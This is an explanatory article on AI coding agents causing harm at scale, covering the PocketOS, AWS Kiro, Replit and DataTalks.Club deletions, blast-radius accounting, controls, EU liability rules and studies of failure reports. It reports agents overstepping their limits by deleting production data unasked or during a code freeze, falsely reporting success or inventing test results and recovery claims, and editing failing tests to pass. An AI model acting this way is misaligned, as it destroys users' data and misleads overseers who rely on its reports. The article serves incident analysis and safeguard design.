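# AI agents that cause harm at scale: bulk messages, mass deletions, automated penalties and the controls that limit them

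## Why can one mistake by an AI agent harm so many people or systems?

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and caused an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the company later got its data back. Earlier in 2026 another agent, OpenClaw, sent more than 500 messages to the software engineer Chris Boyd and his wife and spammed other people he knew, by Boyd's account in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). From May 2026 the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts, by the company's figures in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

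At Discord, a bug in image-matching software turned temporary upload pauses into bans and blocked their automatic reversal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). No AI agent was involved, but one mistake can cause widespread harm in much the same way with any software that already has permission to act on thousands of accounts, messages or files.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and running actions in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. An agent can send an email or run a command itself, whereas a chatbot replies in text and leaves any action to the reader. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition and uses a similar one, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic makes the Claude models, on which many agents run.

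### How an agent acts

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI agent to remind customers about late payments. The request goes to the harness, the program around the model, which passes it to the model with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches the accounts and one that sends email. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as a search for bills older than 30 days. The harness runs the search and returns the result to the model, which produces the next tool call. Many harnesses require a person to approve some calls before they run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that work on a person's own computer, where a session can run to hundreds of rounds and the agent has the same privileges as the person who started it.

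To act on systems elsewhere, an agent usually needs a token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account. A token's scope is what it permits. Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, issues tokens with different scopes. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* lists one kind that gives access to everything in a customer's account, one limited to a single workspace, one limited to a single project, and one that gives an outside application only the access the user has granted it. Railway's servers run any request with a valid token in the same way, whether it comes from a person's command, a scheduled script or an agent.

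Most companies that run software keep a production system, which customers use, and a staging system, which is a copy for testing. Wiping staging may set the engineers back an afternoon, while wiping production takes the service away from everyone who relies on it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, argues that people know the difference even where the software interface treats the two alike, and that an agent often has no model of the difference, or a wrong one. Railway has an interest in that explanation, since its own interface carried out the PocketOS deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it. Even so, if one token gives access to both systems, a mistaken identifier is enough to turn a test into an outage.

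Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that one action or credential could damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the resources and effects that one mistake can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. Credentials, file permissions, network routes and tokens determine its size. Telling an agent to be careful does not reduce the blast radius, because the instruction removes none of those capabilities. Read-only access still leaves some risk, since an agent that cannot change files can put confidential material from them into its output.

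### Three sources of scale

The simplest reason is that an agent can repeat a mistake many times. Each tool call affects one customer or one file and would do little harm alone, but the agent keeps making calls until the task ends or someone stops it. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months earlier. An agent that sent 20 messages a second throughout would send 900 in 45 seconds and 54,000 in 45 minutes.

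Repeated actions can also compound an error. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it.

A bulk action is a single tool call that affects many people, files or systems, so an agent can harm all of them without repeating a mistake. Willison (2025) describes a case in which a delete command named three project folders and, by accident, the user's entire home directory, and wiped most of the user's Mac. Zhong and colleagues found a similar case among public reports of damage by agents. An attempt to delete a single file named with a tilde deleted the home directory, because the tilde also stands for that directory. A mass email likewise acts on many addresses at once. An employee of the Singapore company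 Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI tool to write code for one marketing email, and nearly 100,000 customers had their addresses exposed, according to AsiaOne's *Nearly 100,000 affected* (2026). The AI tool wrote code in that case and was not acting as an agent, but an agent with a mailing tool can make the same call.

One bulk command and thousands of repeated commands can look the same from the outside. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported that a developer, in a since-deleted Reddit post, said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second on average, whether it used one command or thousands. At that rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files.

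A single action on one object can also harm many people if they all rely on that object. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) describes a reported case in which an agent deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says the deletion came weeks before release and erased months of work. A count of files or calls would make this look minor. Car rental firms and their customers similarly relied on PocketOS's database.

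Because of dependence and bulk action, the number of tool calls is a poor guide to damage. In a sample of 998,481 calls through its public interface, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, meaning that nobody could fully undo their effects, as with an email to a customer. Even so, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls, and a call that emails 12,000 customers counts the same as a call that emails one. Anthropic had Claude classify each call in isolation, so the figures don't capture harm that builds up over a session. Anthropic cautions that a single error can have significant consequences even where risky actions are rare.

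### A simple accounting

A rough sum helps to keep these sources apart. Let N be the number of objects (people, files, accounts, servers) that a faulty run reaches:

N = min(P, k × n)

Here P is the number of objects that the agent's permissions allow it to touch, k is the number of objects each call affects, and n is the number of calls completed before someone stops the agent. The minimum is there because an agent with access to 500 accounts cannot suspend a 501st, however long it runs. The damage D is then:

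D = N × e × h × (1 − u)

Here, e is the share of actions that are wrong, h is the harm each wrong action does, and u is the share of that harm that someone later undoes. The formula is an illustration and does not come from incident data. Nobody could estimate h with much confidence beforehand, but the formula helps show which controls could have changed a given outcome.

For example, an agent with access to a list of 50,000 customers might send one message per call, at 20 calls a second, until someone stops it after 10 minutes. Then k is 1 and n is 20 × 600, so the agent has sent 12,000 messages. If every message is wrong and takes two minutes of its reader's time, and none can be taken back, the damage is 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours.

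If the same agent instead makes one call to a mailing tool with a list of 12,000 addresses attached, k is 12,000 and n is 1. The product and the damage are the same, but nobody has 10 minutes to react. A limit of 60 calls a minute would have held the first run to 600 messages, but it would not restrict the second, because a single call is well inside the limit. Watching closely does not help much either. PocketOS's founder was monitoring his agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it, according to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

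Each kind of control acts mainly on one term and affects the two runs differently. The limits below are invented to fit the example. A circuit breaker is a rule outside the model that halts an agent that passes a measured limit.

| Control | Term | 12,000 separate calls | One call to 12,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the token covers 300 customers | P | At most 300 messages | At most 300 messages |
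| Quantity cap: 50 recipients per call | k | No effect, since each call has one recipient | At most 50 messages per call |
| Stopping: a circuit breaker trips after 100 completed calls | n | 100 messages | No effect, since there is only one call |
| Review: a person checks each call first | e | 12,000 prompts to read | One prompt, covering every recipient |
| Undo: the mail system holds each message for five minutes | u | Half the messages recoverable when the agent stops | All recoverable, if someone notices within five minutes |

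Human review is more practical for one bulk action than for many separate ones. A reviewer who carefully checks a single call could stop a bad message from reaching 12,000 people, but nobody will read 12,000 separate prompts. People who see many approval prompts tend to accept them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The table does not show that an agent can get around the quantity cap by repeating a smaller action. If its mailing tool refuses more than 50 recipients per call, the agent can split the list into 240 calls. At 60 calls a minute, the whole list goes out in four minutes. Together, the cap and the rate limit give somebody four minutes to notice, which helps only if somebody is monitoring the agent.

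That is one reason to stack controls. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nesting them, partly because actions that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together. Its layers are, in order, a sandbox (a closed-off area in which a program runs), file isolation, network restrictions, rate limits and a cap on the total budget. In the formula, the sandbox, file isolation and network restrictions lower P, rate limits slow the growth of n, and the budget cap limits the run as a whole.

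Tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do, as the same paper acknowledges. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a summary of a year of agent deployments inside one organization. Broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences, while overly narrow ones left agents working from incomplete information. An agent that cannot see half of the accounts will probably misjudge more of them, so cutting P too far may raise e.

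An average error rate gives little warning of how much harm a bulk action can do. If an agent writes 12,000 separate replies and gets 1% of them wrong, 120 people receive a bad message. If it instead sends everyone the same template, and there is a 1% chance that the template is wrong, the average is still 120, but in any one run either nobody receives a bad message or all 12,000 people do. Most bulk actions are like the template, so an agent can have a long record of clean runs and still cause a large loss on the next one.

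### When harms do not add up

Multiplying N by h assumes that every object is worth the same and that losses simply add up. Neither assumption holds for a firm's only database. Deleting it takes one call and affects one object, so h has to represent the whole loss and multiplying by N adds no information. The value of h also depends on what else survives. If a firm has two copies of its data, losing one is a nuisance, but then losing the other may put the firm out of business, so no fixed value of h per copy can describe both deletions. Also, u may fall as N rises, because a support team that can reverse ten wrongful suspensions in a morning may take weeks to reverse 8,000.

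*Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses part of this with a formal definition that gives each resource a weight. The weight is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the resource contributes to the blast radius, and the infrastructure assigns it at deployment. Each agent has a ceiling and a running total of what it has already used, which the system updates before every action. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the weight fits within what remains under the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.5 and 0.3 already used, an agent can't reach anything weighing more than 0.2, and a production database with a weight of 0.9 was out of reach from the start. When one agent delegates to another, the second inherits the running total and can't have a wider scope, so the paper can prove that reach never grows along the chain. The paper focuses on attackers, but the bound also holds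 for accidents.

The protection depends on accurate weights, so someone has to know before the agent starts which storage volume keeps the business running. The budget also just adds the weights together, which can let through a combination of deletions that is far worse than each one alone. If a database and its only backup are weighted at 0.2 each, the agent can delete both for a total of 0.4, under a ceiling of 0.5, and leave the firm with no copy of the data.

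## How do agents come to delete live databases and infrastructure?

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a single tool call by an AI agent appeared to delete PocketOS's database and its backups. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the data, soon published its own. The two accounts agree on what the agent did but disagree about tokens, backups and recovery.

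### The PocketOS deletion

Rental firms use PocketOS's software to handle reservations, payments and vehicle assignments, and Crane writes that some of them cannot operate without it. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging system, it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to clear the error by deleting a volume, the storage unit where Railway keeps a customer's data.

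The agent needed a token to delete the volume. Crane says it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted, which Crane says he did not know. The agent sent one request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's servers did not require confirmation, and the production data was gone in nine seconds.

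The backups also seemed to be gone. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations and new accounts were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was also still billing the newest customers, even though their accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected that to take weeks to clean up.

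Railway's account, written by Abdelwahab, reprints the same request and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, but it differs from Crane's account on the backups. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who have set up none of their own, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. He says Railway recovered the database with all its data, but he does not specify which copy it used. Crane's fear that three months of records were gone for good therefore turned out to be wrong. At the time, though, Crane could see no newer copy, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

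Both sides later described the recovery as fast. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Leib quotes Crane praising Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out". These accounts are hard to reconcile with Crane's first post, which says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply that it "shouldn't be possible". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. The repair may well have taken half an hour, but by then the rental firms had been without their records for a whole weekend.

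Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS's token had the widest of the available scopes. But he concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. If so, the option of a safer token gave little protection, because an ordinary customer in a hurry would have ended up with the dangerous one.

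### The interruption at AWS

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, two months earlier. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending. The exact day is not public, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives an approximate date of 15 December 2025.

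The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro carry out certain changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. Several employees also described another incident, which involved Amazon's Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

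Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that AWS assigns to a person or a program), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon nevertheless introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes other replies, in which the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

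Amazon's answers about the second incident are not quite consistent. In its published rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which would still allow for an internal failure that customers never saw. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon has published no technical report, so outsiders cannot determine whether a second incident affected AWS.

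Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of the December interruption differ in tone, but both describe an agent, or at least its operator, with more access than the job needed. In its published rebuttal, Amazon does not mention Kiro or describe the change that took Cost Explorer down, so it does not specifically deny the newspaper's central detail, the decision to delete and recreate.

### Replit and SaaStr

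An earlier case, at Replit in July 2025, involved much less valuable data. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

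At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, so there was no separate staging copy that the agent could have damaged instead. SaaStr admits its team had never imagined this arrangement. The deletion followed database queries that came back empty. In a post that Fortune quoted, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

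Replit accepted that its agent had deleted production data while working in development, so the main fact of this case is not in doubt. It is less clear how much the case proves. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and thought "production" was a rather grand word for a pet project he had built quickly to test the tool.

### DataTalks.Club and the swapped file

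*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is the clearest record of how such a deletion develops. In it, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data engineering courses, reconstructs the evening of 26 February 2026 almost hour by hour. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different website to AWS.

Terraform is a tool that builds and removes infrastructure from a written description. It records everything it has built in a state file. When an engineer asks for a change, Terraform compares the description with the state file to determine what to add or remove. Its destroy command removes everything listed in the state file, so whether the command is harmless or disastrous depends on which state file is in the folder.

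Grigorev had decided to put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it. He had also just changed laptops, and the state file, Terraform's record of the existing infrastructure, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev expected five or six new items and saw about a hundred, as he told an interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The agent was already creating them because he was running it in a mode that skips permission checks, and he stopped it partway.

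Grigorev then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. He told Rootly that he had instructed it not to touch production and to show him a list first. While the agent worked, he fetched an archive containing the old state file from the other laptop and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing.

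The agent next proposed running the destroy command instead of removing the duplicates one at a time, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". Terraform's record now listed the real course platform, but Grigorev believed it contained only the duplicates, so he agreed. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the servers and the network, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

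Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night. Then he found that deleting the database had also deleted its backups. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and the support staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone held 1,943,200 rows. The owner of PocketOS also believed for a time that his recent backups were gone, when his host still had a copy that he, like Grigorev, could not see and could not have counted on beforehand.

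Fortune (2026) traces the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file started the trouble, but on its own it led only to unwanted duplicates, which Grigorev could have cleaned up without any rush. The production platform came into danger when the agent swapped the files during the clean-up.

### How the mistakes connect

These cases follow much the same sequence, although the evidence for each part varies. A name, identifier or file refers to something other than what the agent or its user assumes. The agent has permission to do far more than its task requires, and it tries to repair a minor fault by deleting something. Nothing in the system that carries out the deletion stops it.

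| Case | What was mistaken | Excess permission | Deletion as a repair | Check at the moment of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A live volume taken for a staging one, by the agent's later account | A token made for web domains could delete volumes | Yes, to clear a credential mismatch | None |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Not public | The engineer's role, by Amazon's account | Yes, according to the Financial Times | No second approver, according to the Financial Times |
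| Replit | One database for testing and live use, which the user did not realize | The agent could change live data during a freeze | Unclear; it followed empty query results | None that stopped it |
| DataTalks.Club | A state file listing production, taken for a list of duplicates | The agent could remove the whole platform | Yes, to clear up duplicates | The user saw the command and let it run |

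The hardest part to confirm is whether the agent mistook one system for another. Only Grigorev documents such a mistake step by step. At PocketOS, the direct evidence is the agent's own explanation afterward, and nobody has said publicly whether Kiro made this kind of mistake. Kiro may have correctly identified the environment it deleted but misjudged the consequences.

Engineers routinely repair systems by deleting and rebuilding them. If a script can rebuild a broken test environment in ten minutes, starting again is often quicker than finding the fault, and nothing of value is lost. The method fails for anything that contains unique data, since rebuilding a database from its description produces an empty database. Grigorev rebuilt the rest of his infrastructure fairly quickly while he was waiting for AWS, but he got the data back only because AWS had kept a copy. An agent that deletes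 and rebuilds everywhere will be right most of the time in staging, which may be one reason the habit persists.

Narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, whatever the agent assumed about the volume. If the token could only manage domains, the request would have failed and the staging task would have remained unfinished. At DataTalks.Club, Claude had recommended a separate Terraform setup for the new site, which would have kept the course platform out of the agent's working files. Grigorev has since separated the two projects and switched on deletion protection, which prevents a database from being deleted in AWS until someone turns the setting off.

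The DataTalks.Club case also shows that a human check does little good when the person making it shares the agent's mistake. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew what the destroy command does, but he didn't know which state file it would read. A confirmation prompt showing the command would probably not have helped, because he had already seen the command and agreed with it. A list of the resources about to be deleted, including the production database, would have been more likely to alert him to the mistake.

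Abdelwahab also claims, without giving figures, that after a first mistake people stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make matters worse. The DataTalks.Club incident fits this claim fairly well, since the clean-up did far more damage than the original error, but Grigorev was present throughout and kept going too.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked his agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two systems shared the volume's identifier, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent's written statement on the record. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* took it to mean that the AI knew it was going against its guidelines and went ahead anyway. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the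 AI's self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable.

There is reason for doubt because a language model answers such a question by generating new text from what is in the session, which by then included the safety rules, the deletion request, the missing data and a demand for an explanation. That material is likely to produce a fluent story about carelessness, whatever computation led to the tool call. The model may have some access to that earlier computation, but a reader cannot tell from the reply which parts, if any, come from it. PC Gamer's reading also does not follow, because a model can recognize afterwards that an action broke a rule without having taken the rule into account beforehand.

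The wording of the agent's reply gives some reason to doubt its explanation. The reply opens by quoting an order never to guess and then blames the deletion on guessing, so the diagnosis may simply echo the rule. The agent also admits to breaking a rule against destructive git commands, which act on the system that tracks versions of a program's code. Deleting a storage volume through Railway went against the evident purpose of that rule, but it is not a git command, so treating it as a plain breach oversimplifies what happened.

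Some of the confession can be checked against the session's log, which would show whether Crane asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first. The log could not confirm that the agent was guessing, as it claimed.

Replit's agent gave an explanation of the same kind, and part of it was false. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it was describing with complete confidence a system it had no information about. Nobody can test its claim that it panicked, which it made in the same conversation. Lemkin nearly lost his data because of the false claim about rollback, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a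 statement.

What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than what it writes afterwards. Claude sent Grigorev its message about a cleaner and simpler method before the destroy command, when it had no disaster to explain, and the message fits the actions around it. Such a message can still leave out things that influenced the choice. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from the moment before the deletion and change one fact at a time, for example by labelling the volume as production. If the agent deleted the unlabelled volume in 30 runs out of 100 and the labelled one in only 2, confusion between staging and production would look like a real cause. Neither Crane nor Railway describes such a test.

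### Who is at fault?

At least four parties were involved in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the tool that ran it, Railway hosted the data and PocketOS set everything up. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway somewhat more. He argues that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions in production, and that he had paid for the most capable model and written his own safety rules, as the vendors recommend. He says Railway's design exposed every customer to the same accident. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

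Critics replied that Crane was blaming everyone except his own company. In his answer, quoted by PC Gamer, he admitted one mistake, keeping a production key on a computer, but asked whether a driver is at fault when the airbags he paid for turn out not to exist. The comparison works quite well against Cursor, if its guardrails did less than it advertised. It is weaker on backups, because Railway's documentation did contain the warning that Crane quotes, and a company whose customers cannot operate without its data has good reason to keep a recent copy with another provider.

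Railway was in the best position to prevent the loss, because only it could have delayed the request regardless of which model, tool or person sent it. It has partly adopted this approach. Deletions through its API can now be undone within 48 hours, as deletions from its dashboard already could.

Grigorev, by contrast, wrote, "This incident was my fault," and told Rootly that he does not blame Claude for it. He also told Rootly that he would never have made this mistake by hand, because he would not have unpacked a production state file into the working folder and then run the destroy command. The two statements can both be true, because he accepted responsibility for delegating the work, and the error arose from that delegation.

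Amazon makes Kiro, runs AWS and employs the engineer. Blaming the engineer's access protects a product that Amazon sells, so its denial deserves some of the same scepticism as an anonymous leak. Engadget reports that Amazon had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week, which gives the company another reason to defend it. The Decoder argues that Amazon's new safeguards are hard to reconcile with its claim of simple user error. That inference is not very strong, because companies also add safeguards after purely human errors, and peer review guards against both human and AI mistakes.

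Amazon argued that any tool could have done the same with that role. The role did permit the deletion, but that does not explain why an agent would choose to delete the environment. If the newspaper's account is right, the interruption happened because an engineer granted too much access and an agent then used it badly. Comparing how often engineers and agents with identical permissions make such a choice would help test Amazon's argument. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish error rates with or without them.

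### Destroyed data under EU product law

From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules on product liability will settle some of these questions for some victims. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable if the injured person shows that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, as a European Parliament summary explains, so it covers none of the four incidents.

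The directive recognizes the destruction or corruption of data as damage in its own right, and compensation includes the cost of recovering the data. But it protects only people, not companies, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The exclusion is stricter for data than for physical property. The directive covers a laptop used for both work and private life, but its recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude data with any professional use.

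Under the directive, a family could claim compensation if a defective agent deleted photographs from their home computer. PocketOS could not, because it is a company and its database was used for business, and neither could the rental firms. A traveller who lost money because no car was waiting could not claim for that loss alone, since the directive excludes purely economic losses. The position of the DataTalks.Club students is less clear. They are natural persons and their homework may be private to them, but the platform also used those records to run its courses, and a court would have to decide whether that use was professional.

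A backup can also remove the basis for a claim, because someone who gets the data back at no cost has not necessarily suffered a material loss. If they have to pay for the recovery, as Grigorev did when he upgraded his support contract, they can point to a loss, provided that the data was private.

For people the directive covers, several of the arguments about fault matter less. If more than one manufacturer is liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the manufacturers then divide the bill among themselves. If a court treated the model as a defective component of a coding tool, both the toolmaker and the model maker could be liable. A third party's mistake does not reduce what they owe, but the injured person's own mistake can, so a user who had switched off permission checks might receive less or nothing. A manufacturer cannot use its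 terms of service to avoid liability, and a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe.

Most people would find it difficult to prove a defect in an AI system. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive requires a court to presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Companies that lose their own data get none of this help and have to rely on their contracts and other national law, both of which the directive leaves in place. Crane wrote the day after the deletion that he had already contacted lawyers.

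## What do collected reports say about the causes and the damage?

The deletions at PocketOS, AWS, Replit and DataTalks.Club illustrate how such failures unfold, but four incidents are too few to establish which causes are common. Two research teams looked for patterns in much larger collections of public complaints. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 failures of coding assistants, many of which did not involve lost files. Both studies draw almost entirely on coding tools, so their evidence has little bearing on agents that send email or manage customer accounts.

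### 290 reports of damaged or exposed files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers store code and post complaints about software. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities (11). The team left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, OpenAI's Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Google's Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28. Eight other tools accounted for the remaining 35.

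The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, in which an agent did actual harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated harm. They developed these categories by labelling 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers refined the definitions as they reviewed its output. They describe the harm in the 158 incidents as confirmed, but the evidence comes from public posts, and few outsiders could have inspected the computers concerned.

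The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding any report that lacked the relevant information. Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%. Some agents replaced working code with placeholders, and others emptied files. Overwriting is easier to miss than deletion because the file keeps its name and location. Deletion made up 39% of the harm, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17%.

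In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on. It reached system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. Agents often have good reason to leave the project folder, because ordinary programs keep their settings elsewhere. But one agent installing an add-on corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the tokens stored there. In another case, as at PocketOS, the agent was trying to fix a minor fault. A header, a small file needed to build a program, was missing, and the agent removed the whole set of tools for building software.

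In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 21%, the agent recognized the harm and apologized. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. The paper calls these accounts lies, but a public complaint can establish only that a statement was false. A rule requiring agents to stop and report any damage would have helped little in most of these cases, because it works only if the agent detects the damage.

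Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% described a loss that nobody could fully reverse. The loss was total in 23% and partial in 17%, often because the user had not yet saved the latest work to version control. Another 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to repair. The 40% is probably higher than the rate for all file mistakes by agents, because people who restore a file in a minute have little reason to report it.

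Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of reported cases and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, the affected user never found out, and the reports came from security researchers, typically about secrets that had leaked silently. These figures leave out losses that nobody has discovered, such as an old folder of photographs that an agent deleted without the owner noticing.

All these percentages include the 49 exploits, so they are harder to apply to accidents alone. The exploits presumably raise the share of leaks, since attackers often aim to steal secrets, and lower the share of deletions.

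### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues also assigned causes to all 290 reports. They counted the model as a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. These total 491, so at least 101 reports involve more than one of the three.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main kinds of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
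| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147); rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80); approval of a prompt that did not show the effects (31) |

The most frequent model error, with 76 reports, was pursuing the wrong goal. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Others changed a failing test so that it would pass instead of fixing the faulty program. In another 50 reports, the model had the right goal but the wrong scope. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.

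Limits on access work much better against errors of scope than against the wrong choice of action. An agent that can write only to the files it created cannot delete anyone else's, but it can still delete the right files when it should have archived them. In 27 reports the agent used a tool incorrectly. In one case, a command with misplaced quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its context, the text it receives at each step. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the context. Context has a limited size, so in a long session the harness replaces older material with a summary. For example, a user might start by telling an agent to always put quotation marks around file names. If the summary omits that rule, the model continues without it, but the user can still see the rule in the conversation and may assume it applies.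 Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve this, because a model cannot follow a rule that is missing from its context. The harness would have to supply the rule again.

Ignored instructions are harder to explain. One agent's explanation was that it concentrates on solving the problem and skips checking the rules. That may be right, but it was given after the event, like the confession at PocketOS, and deserves the same caution.

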